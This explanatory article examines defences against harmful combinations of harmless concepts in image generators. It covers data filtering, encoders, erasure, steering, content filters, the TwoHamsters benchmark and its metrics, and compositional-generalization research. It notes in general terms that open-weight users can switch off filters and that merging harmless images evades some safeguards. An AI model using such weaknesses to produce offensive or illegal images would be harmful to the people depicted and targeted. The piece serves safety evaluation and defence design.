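# Data filtering or changes inside the model: how to make image generators safe when harm comes from combining harmless concepts

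## Where safety measures can act in an image generator

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs' FLUX models or the image tool inside ChatGPT, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these programs on huge collections of captioned images, many of them from the web. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues point out in *No Safe Dose* (2026) that such collections almost inevitably include violence, sexual material and hate imagery. Most defences target explicit harm, which is visible in a single depicted concept, such as gore or nudity. Harmful combinations instead involve two or more concepts that are each acceptable alone but break a stated safety policy when depicted together. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a syringe and white powder, which together suggest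 drug use.

People use "filtering" for two different defences, and the disagreement over harmful combinations depends on which one a writer means. Data filtering removes images from the training data before the developer trains the model, which changes what the model learns. A content filter is a classifier that screens a user's prompt or the finished image and blocks some of them, without changing the model.

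The literature often groups the filtering of training data with the filtering of prompts and finished images. Under "filtering-based defenses", *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) lists both the safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion, which inspects finished images, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers retrained the model on censored data. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) pairs "external filtering" with "data censorship" in a heading, and the passage below it opens with prompt classifiers and image checkers. By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers training data filtering, input filtering and output filtering under three headings in its November 2024 report on synthetic content.

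### From prompt to picture

Suppose a user types "a fox asleep on a library chair". The prompt first goes to the text encoder, a neural network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding depends on context, so "chair" has a different embedding after "library" than after "electric".

Many older generators use CLIP as their text encoder, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned images so that a picture and its matching text receive similar numbers. Newer ones often use a whole language model. *Lens* (2026) chose GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters, after comparing four versions of a small test model that differed only in the encoder. In both designs the encoder has already been trained, and the image developers usually freeze it, leaving its parameters fixed while they train everything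 else. Removing pictures from the generator's training data therefore doesn't change the associations already in the encoder. Those associations can matter a good deal. For example, *Lens* reports that a strong encoder lets a generator trained only on English captions take prompts in other languages.

The embeddings then guide the backbone, the network that produces the image. In most current systems it works by diffusion. During training, the developer takes a captioned picture, usually compresses it with a second network (an autoencoder) into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and adds random noise to it in many small steps. Xie, Liu and Zhang, in their survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), write one step as

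$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image or latent after $t$ steps, and $\beta_t$ is a small preset number. Each step shrinks the previous version slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\beta_t$, until nothing recognisable remains. The backbone receives a noisy version, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the average squared error small:

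$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

To draw the fox, the system runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it. The autoencoder then expands the cleaned latent into a full picture. (Many recent models, including FLUX, use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network learns a direction of travel from noise to image.) The training objective rewards accurate prediction on whatever images the developer supplied, without distinguishing harmful pictures from harmless ones. The backbone learns from those images and their captions what foxes and chairs look like and how things fit together in a scene.

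The words reach the picture through cross-attention. At every location in the half-formed image, the backbone computes a query vector from the image features. From each token's embedding it computes a key and a value. Stacking these vectors into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A location then receives a blend of the token values in those proportions. Where the animal is taking shape, "fox" should get most of the weight.

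Early diffusion models used a U-Net backbone, built mainly from convolution layers, with cross-attention as a distinct part. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) explains that this separation made targeted edits fairly easy. Many newer backbones are diffusion transformers, which process text and image tokens together in the same attention layers. This design is less modular, but according to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), its internal activations depend on the noisy image and the denoising step as well as the text, so a defence placed there can respond to the image as it forms and not only to the wording.

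This account does not fit every product. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the earlier ones. Some unified designs have no separate text encoder, so a defence that replaces the encoder cannot be applied to them.

After this main phase of training, called pre-training, developers nearly always fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They might do this to make the pictures more attractive or to suppress certain content. Outsiders can also fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

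### Where each defence sits

Data filtering comes first, before the model is trained. Typically, a classifier scores every image in the training set and the developer discards those it flags. NIST also lists dropping everything from websites known to host abuse material, or training only on vetted sources such as licensed stock photographs, though it warns that vetted sources may be costly and supply too few images for larger models. Automation is hard to avoid because training sets are now so large. Black Forest Labs (2026), for example, reports more than a billion images in its training-data summary for FLUX 3. Any automatic filter makes errors, so the developer has to choose between letting some harmful images through and discarding harmless ones that the model could have learned from.

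The text encoder is the second place where safety measures can act. SafeCLIP, for example, is a version of CLIP retrained to weaken its representation of unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues call the encoder an upstream commitment because a developer cannot easily swap it once pre-training has begun. Xie and colleagues describe changes at this level as lightweight and often transferable between models. These accounts differ mostly because replacing an encoder is harder than editing one. A new encoder produces embeddings that the backbone was not trained to use, while a careful edit is meant to keep the embeddings of harmless prompts close to the originals. SafeText, one of the methods in the survey, trains the encoder to do this while also pushing the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their original values.

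After a model is trained, a developer can try concept erasure, which changes the model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Erasure methods may alter the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the backbone. They all rely on an assumption that Xie and colleagues state openly, that a concept occupies a part of the model's internal representation at least partly separate from neighbouring concepts. Preference training also changes the weights. People or an automatic judge pick the best of several images, and further training makes images of the preferred kind more likely. This becomes a safety measure if those judging mark down unsafe images.

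Steering changes the image as the model generates it, without changing the model's weights. Diffusion systems commonly make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and amplify the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion, an early steering method, adds a third prediction based on a description of unsafe content and shifts the image away from that content. The method depends on the model's own knowledge of what is unsafe, which, according to *Beyond the Safety Tax*, limits how well it adapts to new threats.

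Content filters act before and after the image model runs. A prompt filter may be a list of blocked words, a trained classifier or a language model that checks the request against a written policy. An image filter checks the generated picture and, where users can upload pictures for editing, may check those too. Some products combine both kinds of filter with data filtering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes one such service. OpenAI used safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data. When a request arrives, a language model checks it against policy before the image model receives it. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about intent and content rules, then checks all text and image inputs, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

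Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the generative model and the system around it. A company that runs its own service controls both, but one that publishes its weights can only ask users to keep the surrounding system in place. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos note in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) that users can bypass external safety mechanisms simply by downloading the model and switching them off. They can also switch off steering, because it is code that runs alongside the weights. Data filtering, erasure and preference training affect the weights themselves, so undoing them takes some retraining.

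### The dispute

Supporters of data filtering start from the training objective. A backbone gets no practice at producing kinds of image that are missing from its data, so removing harmful images should weaken its ability to generate them. NIST says that models are more likely to be able to generate sexual abuse imagery if their training data included it. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) extends the argument to combinations, saying that limiting a model's exposure to nude and pornographic pictures can also hinder a user who tries to combine lawful features into an unlawful composite. Friedrich and colleagues, whose first author works at the same company, add that data filtering is inexpensive and, for open-weight models, more durable than defences that users can strip out. The low cost depends on filtering before the first training run. Applying it to a finished model means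 retraining, which for Stable Diffusion would take over 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).

The other side starts from the fact that people want image generators to combine concepts in new ways. A good model can draw a fox asleep on a library chair from what it has learned about foxes and chairs, even if its training data contains no such photograph. The same ability, which NIST calls "compositional generation", can produce a harmful picture from parts that no ordinary data filter would have reason to remove. NIST acknowledges this, though it recommends data filtering. Removing the parts as well would deprive a medical illustrator of syringes, so on this view safety measures have to act on how concepts are joined. In the April 2026 paper that introduced TwoHamsters, a benchmark for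 harmful combinations, Zhang and colleagues argue that current alignment strategies, which rely mostly on feature filtering and on erasing single concepts, "suffer from systemic omissions". They write that future alignment "should not merely be data-centric feature filtering". They want "logic-oriented" defences, which would keep apart concepts that are harmful together while leaving the model's knowledge of each intact. This is still a goal rather than a method. The defences in their experiments were content filters and concept erasure, and none of the experiments changed a generator's training data.

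Many researchers and developers recommend layers of both kinds. Black Forest Labs filters its pre-training data, fine-tunes the trained model to suppress certain concepts and supplies content filters for deployment, and says that there are "no silver bullets". Although Friedrich and colleagues are interested in training data, they also advise adding a safer text encoder and defences against adversarial prompts. The sentence from Zhang and colleagues is also compatible with data filtering, because it includes the word "merely". A developer who wants several layers has to decide on some of them early, since the training data and the encoder are expensive to change after pre-training, while a hosted service can replace its content filters at any time.

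## Identifying and measuring harmful combinations

Whether a combination is harmful depends on a policy, meaning a stated rule about what a generator may depict. Zhang and colleagues represent the policy as a function $\mathcal{F}$ that gives 1 for acceptable content and 0 for unacceptable content. They write $G$ for the generator and $v_1 \oplus v_2$ for two concepts drawn in one scene. Two concepts form a harmful combination when

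$$\mathcal{F}(v_1)=1,\qquad \mathcal{F}(v_2)=1,\qquad \mathcal{F}\big(G(v_1\oplus v_2)\big)=0$$

One of the milder pairs in the TwoHamsters benchmark is a car and a wine bottle. Suppose a policy forbids pictures that make drink-driving look normal. A picture of a car or a bottle of wine is allowed, but one of a driver drinking from the bottle at the wheel is not. A picture of a sealed bottle in a shopping bag on the back seat is also allowed, even though it contains both concepts. Whether the combination breaks the policy therefore depends on the picture that the generator produces, and can't be determined from the two words alone.

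The definition also covers groups of more than two concepts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an Asian person, thick glasses and a calculator, which together repeat a stereotype. TwoHamsters covers 51 pairs, but a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so nobody could check every group in advance.

### Harms of meaning and harms of depiction

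The 51 pairs include two kinds of harm that call for different defences. One kind comes from what the combination means. A picture of a mosque with a pig is insulting because Islam regards pigs as unclean and people have used them to desecrate mosques. A viewer who knew neither fact would see only a building and an animal. Similarly, a picture of a Black person with a watermelon is offensive because of a long history of racist caricature in the United States.

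A harm of depiction occurs when the whole picture is recognisably harmful, or illegal in itself, whatever the viewer knows about culture or history. For example, any viewer would see cruelty in a picture of someone cutting a cat with a knife. The gravest case is sexual imagery of children, which a generator might assemble from features that are lawful separately. A syringe beside white powder is a borderline case, because it suggests drug use only to people who know how some drugs are taken, although most adults know this.

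When the harm lies in what an image depicts, the harmful content is stable enough for a classifier to learn to recognise it. A developer can run that classifier on both the training data and finished images. Sometimes the developer can also leave out one of the combined concepts, such as nudity.

Harm that comes from what an image means may leave no visual sign. Zhang and colleagues found that images of harmful combinations lay between the clusters for their two harmless parts in CLIP's feature space, and matched plain descriptions of their contents much better than texts naming the harm. A defence therefore has to get the meaning from another source, such as labelled examples or a written policy. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a combination that is harmless today may become offensive as subcultures and social norms shift. A hosted service can keep up with such changes more easily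 than the publisher of an open-weight model. Removing either concept is rarely an option, because users have ordinary reasons to ask for each one, as with mosques and pigs.

Recognising harmful combinations is hard even for strong models. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested whether AI systems could spot sets of images that are individually harmless but unsafe together. When the systems saw each set joined into one image, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 71.43% of the unsafe sets and wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 64.11% and GPT-5.4 caught 58.54%. Four commercial moderation services caught only between 10.45% and 29.97%.

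People also disagree about these judgements, and some pairs in TwoHamsters are debatable. The benchmark labels a child in an arcade as underage gambling, though children play ordinary games in most arcades. It labels an Asian person with a mathematical formula as a demeaning stereotype, which would cover a portrait of a Chinese mathematician at a blackboard. Other pairs include a city with a sandstorm, a kitchen with a flask, and a student with a worn-out backpack. Each pair could appear in a harmful picture, but banning it would mostly block innocent ones.

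Zhang and colleagues had trouble classifying the pairs. They first sorted them into ten categories, then found that pairs involving religious insult caused "severe classification disputes" over whether they belonged under hate, harassment or humiliation. Their revised paper merges the ten categories into six. Some pairs ended up in very different categories, such as a child with a wine bottle, which moved from hate to regulated goods.

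Excessive blocking is common. *OVERT* (2025) measures how often image generators refuse harmless prompts, using 4,600 that resemble risky ones, and includes a companion set of 1,785 unsafe prompts. Testing a defence against harmful combinations requires similar sets, including harmless prompts that contain both concepts of a listed pair.

### How TwoHamsters works

Zhang and colleagues drew the ten categories from the usage policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, and from earlier academic benchmarks. The categories are disturbing content, harassment, hate, humiliation, illegal acts, politics, public health harm, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They found candidate pairs by asking a language model to play people of different occupations, faiths, races, ages and genders, aiming to reduce the blind spots of a small research team. Experts then selected the 51 pairs.

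For each pair, the language model Qwen-Flash wrote prompts in sets of three. One prompt includes both concepts, and the other two each include one concept with no hint of the other. The model's instructions were to make the two concepts interact in a way that brings out the harm, and to avoid explicit risk words. It also varied the style, from "cinematic" to "technical blueprint", so that the prompts would not all follow one template.

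This produced about 100,000 candidates. An automatic filter removed near-duplicates. A second filter generated images from each set and kept the set only if both concepts were clearly visible in the combined picture. Two reviewers then independently checked each remaining sample, and an expert committee settled disagreements. The reviewers removed about 5% of samples as borderline, which left about 17,500 prompts in the April 2026 version. Two out of three are single-concept controls, so only about 5,850 prompts ask for a harmful combination.

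The categories vary widely in size. Illegal acts and hate account for 46% of the prompts, while public health harm accounts for 1%, from just two pairs. An overall score therefore mostly reflects a few large categories.

The benchmark's main safety measure is the defence rate, which Zhang and colleagues call MDR. It is the share of harmful-combination prompts that do not yield an image judged to show the harmful combination. Let $A(I,v)$ be 1 if concept $v$ appears in image $I$ and 0 otherwise, and let $U(I)$ be 1 if the image conveys the unsafe meaning. For $N$ prompts,

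$$\text{defence rate}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U(I_i)\,A(I_i,v_{i1})\,A(I_i,v_{i2})$$

Concept retention measures the cost of a defence to ordinary users. It is the share of $M$ harmless prompts for which the requested concept still appears:

$$\text{concept retention}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}A(I_j,v_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate it once for the separate concepts in the combination (SCR) and once for unrelated concepts (NCR). For a model defended against the mosque-and-pig pair, SCR would show whether the model can still draw a pig, and NCR would show whether it can still draw a bicycle.

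Both forms of retention test concepts one at a time, so a defence that blocked every picture containing both a child and an arcade could score 100% on all three measures. The revised paper adds a rate for safe prompts with several concepts, which helps to show whether a defence makes the model worse at combining concepts in general. A test of innocent pictures of the listed pairs is still needed.

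The scoring has a related weakness. An automatic evaluator called MCCU-ViT judges the images, using a CLIP image encoder with three small classifiers on top, one for each of the two concepts and one for the category of harm. In the April version, the concept classifiers were right more than 98% of the time and the harm classifier only about 80%, so Zhang and colleagues gave priority to the concept classifiers. If these find both concepts with high confidence, the evaluator looks up the pair in the benchmark's list and assigns the harm category listed there.

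In practice, $U$ is close to a test of whether both objects are present, so the sealed bottle on the back seat would count as a failure. This may matter little for an undefended generator, since the prompts describe a harmful arrangement and a capable model will usually produce one. It matters much more for logic-oriented alignment, because a defence that drew both concepts in a harmless arrangement would be doing what Zhang and colleagues want, yet their evaluator would probably count it as a failure.

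Three experts rated 500 TwoHamsters images on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the evaluator's. On 500 images from HarmfulCmb, another dataset whose combinations the evaluator had not seen in training, the correlation fell to 0.49. The evaluator is reasonably reliable for the 51 listed pairs, but the lower figure gives little support to the revised paper's claim that the evaluator can replace human annotators for large-scale evaluation.

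### Results for ten open generators

The April version tested ten generators, all with downloadable weights. The table gives their defence rates and their concept retention for the parts of the combinations. The last column shows how often a generator with no safety mechanism would leave out at least one of the two concepts if it drew each independently at the rate in the third column. That column does not come from Zhang and colleagues.

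| Generator | Defence rate (%) | Concept retention, SCR (%) | Expected to miss at least one concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.91 | 89.21 | 20.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.00 | 89.55 | 19.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 29.54 | 93.36 | 12.8 |
| Janus-Pro | 19.01 | 90.90 | 17.4 |
| SDXL | 16.64 | 95.86 | 8.1 |
| PixArt-α | 11.34 | 98.14 | 3.7 |
| Playground 2.5 | 10.29 | 97.10 | 5.7 |
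| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.45 | 98.05 | 3.9 |
| CogView4 | 3.28 | 98.38 | 3.2 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.48 | 99.56 | 0.9 |

FLUX.1 produced the harmful combination for all but about 28 of the 5,850 prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction-following and safety conflict. In their view, risk increases as models improve, because newer models follow prompts more faithfully but lack the social reasoning to detect when the result is offensive.

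This accurately describes what users can obtain. A person who wants one of these pictures will get it from FLUX.1 almost every time and from Stable Diffusion 1.4 about three times in five. But it is misleading as a comparison of how safe the models are by design, because an image that merely lacks one of the two concepts counts as defended. For example, a model that was asked for a mosque with a pig and drew only the mosque scores the same as one that detected the insult.

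The last column assumes that the two concepts appear independently. If each appears in 89.21% of images, both appear in 0.8921 × 0.8921, or 79.6%, of them. About 20% of prompts then fail to produce the combination even without a safety mechanism, which is half of Stable Diffusion 1.4's defence rate. If each concept appears in 99.56% of images, as with FLUX.1, under 1% of prompts fail.

For FLUX.1, CogView4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Janus-Pro, the simple calculation comes within two percentage points of the measured rate. For the other six, the measured rate is roughly two to three times the prediction. The calculation probably understates how often these models fail, because it uses single-concept prompts and two concepts in one scene are harder to draw. Older generators often drop one or blend them together. Some of the remaining gap could reflect real safety training, but the benchmark's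 figures can be explained without it. Janus-Pro is newer than SDXL and has a higher defence rate, but it is also worse at drawing single concepts.

Results for individual pairs in the revised paper fit this explanation. Averaged across models, fire at Notre-Dame de Paris has a defence rate near zero, while fire at a school has one of the highest. A safety mechanism is unlikely to protect schools but not cathedrals. A more likely reason is that Notre-Dame is famous and its 2019 fire was widely photographed, so generators draw it recognisably and the evaluator detects it. The pair of an Asian person and a mathematical formula also has one of the highest defence rates, perhaps because many generators draw formulas badly.

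Zhang and colleagues also found that defence rates vary by category, averaging 21.85% across the ten models for sexual content but only 11.09% for hate and 8.81% for harassment. They infer that existing safety work has concentrated on explicit visual hazards and neglected social ones. However, the highest average is 23.64%, for humiliation, which consists largely of religious insults such as pairing a mosque with a pig. Differences in how easily models draw each pair could also produce this ranking.

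The choice of prompts adds to FLUX.1's poor result. When Zhang and colleagues built the revised benchmark, they kept a prompt only if FLUX.1 could draw the target concepts. This is a sensible way to remove confusing prompts, but it means the benchmark contains only prompts that FLUX.1 is known to handle, and the other models may not handle all of them.

### Separating safety from inability

Explicit harm is a useful comparison because it usually requires a generator to draw only one harmful thing. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a different research group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran eight open generators on 6,432 prompts, mostly for explicit harms such as pornography, gore and drug crime. They counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images showed the intended risk. Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded on 79.0% of prompts and FLUX on 88.9%, a gap of about 10 percentage points, compared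 with 40 in TwoHamsters. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, including the second attempt at each prompt, but a smaller gap for explicit harm is what one would expect if older models mainly struggle to combine several concepts.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* also concludes that more capable models carry more risk, although one of its own results shows that a capable model need not be risky in every category. PixArt-α produced the requested image for only 20.8% of explicitly pornographic prompts, against 97.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet it succeeded on 92.8% of prompts about weapons and conflict. Its low rate on pornography therefore doesn't come from a general lack of capability. According to the study, PixArt's developers probably built in some restriction on that category. Capability raises the risk of a harm when nobody has acted to prevent it, which seems to be the case for most of the combinations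 in TwoHamsters.

In their revised paper, Zhang and colleagues accept that part of the apparent safety of weaker models comes from failing to draw the combination. They add a conditional defence rate, which considers only the images in which both concepts appear. If $a$ is the share of harmful-combination prompts for which both appear, the published figures for FLUX.1 fit the formula

$$\text{conditional defence rate}=1-\frac{1-\text{defence rate}}{a}$$

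On the revised set of about 20,000 prompts, FLUX.1 has a defence rate of 1.57% and $a$ is 99.35%. The formula gives 1 − 0.9843/0.9935, or 0.93%, which matches the figure in the paper. The correction is small because FLUX.1 almost always draws both concepts, but it would be much larger for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The conditional rate compares undefended generators more fairly, but it can miss a defence that works. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave out the pig whenever a prompt also mentions a mosque. Each time this succeeds, the image lacks one of the two concepts, so the conditional rate excludes it. Refusals are excluded too. Someone judging a defence should therefore run the same generator on the same prompts with and without it, and measure how much the ordinary defence rate rises. Concept retention then shows whether the defence achieved this by damaging the generator's ability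 to depict the individual concepts.

That advice also applies to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on censored data. Its defence rate is 11 points lower than version 1.4's, but the filter is not the only difference between the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that data filtering fails against harmful combinations or makes them worse. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, went through a separate training run and draws single concepts more reliably, so its defence rate would probably have fallen with or without the filter. Its developers also designed the filter to remove explicit images and had no reason to look for these 51 pairs.

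### Hosted systems and newer models

The April version of TwoHamsters tested no hosted commercial system, so its results don't cover services that place content filters around the model. The revised paper expands the test to 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-image-2, which Zhang and colleagues accessed through its API. It also finds that harmful combinations still occur when users supply harmless pictures and ask the system to merge or edit them.

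For *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe images and turned each into several tasks with the same intended result. In one task, the system receives a plain text prompt. In another, it receives two reference images that look harmless separately and must combine them. Three multimodal models judged the outputs.

From plain text prompts, GPT-5's image tool produced harmful images 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5's did so 44.0% of the time. When combining two pictures, GPT-5 rose to 34.8% and Gemini stayed level at 43.5%. Three open models could also combine pictures, and they produced harmful results less often than either commercial system:

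| Model | Harmful from a text prompt (%) | Harmful from combining images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 26.1 |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 28.2 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 28.5 |

OmniGen2 has a lower risk score than GPT-5 for combining images, most likely because it fails to carry out this harder task. On text prompts, it is about twice as likely as GPT-5 to produce something harmful, and Lee and colleagues describe the open models as generating output whether or not a request is safe. They acknowledge that risk scores cannot distinguish robust alignment from "mere instruction-following failure", so they ask each model whether its own output is unsafe and measure how often it agrees with the outside judges. This tests whether a model can recognise harm, but not whether a harmless-looking image contains what the prompt asked for.

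They also ask whether better models are less safe, and report a correlation of 0.53 between scores on a standard test of image composition and the rate of harmful images. The evidence is thin. Of the four open models whose scores they compare, UniWorld-V1 has the second-best composition score but the lowest rate of harmful images.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison, separates refusal from drawing ability more clearly, but it tests a related kind of harm rather than pairs of harmless concepts. Zhu and colleagues asked 11 generators for images that would help someone do harm, such as a diagram of a dangerous procedure or a forged record. These images need not look shocking, and their harm often depends on how text, layout and pictures work together. Zhu and colleagues recorded how often each system refused. They gave each image that was produced two scores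 from 1 to 5, one for how faithfully it followed the prompt and one for how fully it realised the harm.

The 11 systems refused 2.45% of requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, and also had the highest scores for both fidelity (4.64) and harm (4.93). Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, at 0.45%, and had the lowest scores for both (3.73 and 3.68). Wan would look like the safest system if judged only by the harm in its pictures, even though it refused almost nothing.

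Across the 11 systems, the rank correlation between fidelity and harm was 0.96. Some of this correlation is built into the test, because every prompt asks for something harmful, so a faithful picture will score highly on both. The refusal figures still show that hosted systems released in 2025 and 2026 do not reliably stop requests whose harm lies outside the familiar explicit categories. These systems may treat pairs of harmless concepts differently. Reporting how often they refuse the TwoHamsters prompts, separately from how often they fail to draw them, would show whether they do.

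## Testing the argument that data filtering cannot prevent harmful combinations

The TwoHamsters tests measure what finished generators draw, but Zhang and colleagues also use them to draw a conclusion about training data. They write that current safeguards, which in their words "rely on explicit data filtering", are "fundamentally inadequate" against harmful combinations. The argument behind that conclusion has four steps:

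1. Each part of a harmful combination is acceptable on its own.
2. A useful generator has to learn those parts.
3. A generator can combine parts that it has only seen separately.
4. Removing every picture of the combination from the training data therefore does not remove the ability to draw it.

These steps need different kinds of evidence. The parts of a harmful combination are acceptable by definition, once a policy specifies which pictures it forbids. Whether a generator must learn those parts depends on its users.

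The argument depends on the claim that generators can combine concepts that appeared only separately in their training data. Testing this requires experiments in which researchers control the data and know that the combination is missing. An odd picture from a commercial generator isn't enough evidence, because its training set may have contained something similar among a billion images. The claim also has to hold for the particular pair of concepts in question, since a model might combine some pairs easily and others hardly at all.

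Even if all of this is true, it follows only that the model can still produce the harmful picture. How often it would do so and how good the picture would be are separate questions.

### Experiments with held-out combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight possible combinations. The training set included only four: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The models received a code for the three properties instead of a written prompt, so that a weak text encoder could not distort the results.

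The researchers then asked the model to generate the four kinds of shape they had held out. Large blue triangles, small red triangles and small blue circles each differ from some shape in the training data in one property, but small blue triangles differ from every training shape in at least two.

The models eventually drew all four. By about the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), shapes and sizes were roughly right, but until about the tenth the models drew most things in red, the most common colour in their data. Around epoch 20, they began to use blue correctly in the held-out pictures that differed from the training data by one property. They did not draw small blue triangles until around epoch 40, well after they had mastered the pictures they were trained on.

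Okawa and colleagues explain that this last ability appeared suddenly because a picture is correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. They scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size. With 50% accuracy on each property, a model gets all three right about 13% of the time; with 90%, about 73%. The average of the three scores rose smoothly during training, but the product stayed low until the model had learned colour, then jumped. The jump therefore depends partly on the choice of score, but the product is the right score for a harmful combination because a picture does no harm until it contains all the parts.

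They also give a simple model of the process. Suppose a generator needs $n$ separate skills, has a probability $p$ of learning each one at every training step, and never forgets. If the skills are independent, the probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n)=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single skill reaches a probability of 90% after 45 steps. Three skills together reach it after 66 steps, and ten after 89. The time grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so even elaborate combinations appear not long after simple ones. A developer who finds that a half-trained model cannot draw a harmful combination should therefore test it again after training.

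Composition failed when the training data tied two properties together. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on some of the missing pictures did not solve the problem, and in some runs the model lost things it had already learned. Okawa and colleagues show a similar failure in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which can draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggles to do so with pandas. It tends to tint the background or the lighting instead, probably because the pandas in its training data were nearly all black and white.

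Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from coloured shapes directly to large generators. When they trained a model on photographs of faces that varied in gender, smile and hair colour, it only partly followed the same order of learning. The model learned to generate one held-out combination before the combinations in the training set. They attribute this to the imbalance between women and men in the data.

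### When composition fails

Most harmful combinations involve two different things in one scene, which is harder to generate than one shape in a new colour. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, tested this by pairing ten values of one concept with ten of another, making 100 pairs. They withheld between 10 and 80 of the pairs from training, but every individual value still appeared in the training data. Their models were small, with about 90 million parameters, and were trained on 10,000 to 100,000 images.

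The more pairs Jeong and colleagues withheld from training, the worse the models drew the missing ones. New colour pairs for two objects were easiest, new pairings of number and colour were harder, and new pairings of angle and colour were hardest. More training images improved the results for missing pairs, but the results still declined as more pairs were withheld, and longer training brought no further gain. In a more realistic version with objects such as dogs, beds and laptops, models asked for two objects that had never appeared together often drew only one of them or got the second one wrong.

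A data filter aimed at one harmful pair withholds very little by comparison. If a developer deletes every picture of a mosque with a pig, the model still trains on pictures of mosques with cars and pigs with farmhouses. This resembles the part of the experiment where few pairs are missing and composition works best. However, web photographs do not cover all combinations evenly. Many harmless pairs are missing too, so some harmful pairs may be among sparsely covered combinations that the model composes badly even without a filter.

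Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, looked at why composition breaks down. They did not use one prompt naming two objects. They took a model's separate predictions for each object and added them together. If $S_0$ is the model's prediction for a baseline of mostly empty rooms, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are its predictions for rooms with a couch and rooms with a painting, the combined prediction is

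$$S = S_0 + (S_1 - S_0) + (S_2 - S_0)$$

Each $S$, called a score, gives the direction to change a noisy picture to make it more like the target. The formula starts with the empty room and adds the change each object makes.

In the easy version of the experiment, nearly half of the training pictures for each object showed both objects. In the hard version, fewer than 2% did. The model still sometimes drew a couch and a painting together in the hard version, though it often drew only one. When Soiffer and colleagues replaced the painting with a coffee table, the two objects never appeared together, and the pictures were badly warped. The model can draw a couch and a painting almost independently because one stands on the floor and the other hangs on the wall, but it has to fit a couch and a table into the same floor space.

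The problem arises because the model has to make predictions for half-formed pictures unlike those it trained on, where its errors are largest. Soiffer and colleagues confirmed this in a numerical version of the task where they could calculate the right answer. With exact scores, the distance from the correct result was 0.11. With scores learned from 10,000 samples, it was 0.39, and a correction technique meant to improve composition raised it to as much as 2.82.

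These failures do not mean that FLUX would also fail. Soiffer and colleagues limit their claim to "vanilla" diffusion models, which have no special design or training for composition. They suggest that latent diffusion, which most current generators already use in some form, might do better. Users also name both things in one prompt, which differs from adding up separate predictions.

Theoretical work gives the same role to separate regions. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether models could generate scenes with more objects than any training picture contained. In the models that succeeded, but not in those that failed, the prediction at each point depended only on a few pixels and a few of the instructions. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports experiments in which combining models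 of single objects worked for several objects, but got worse as the number rose.

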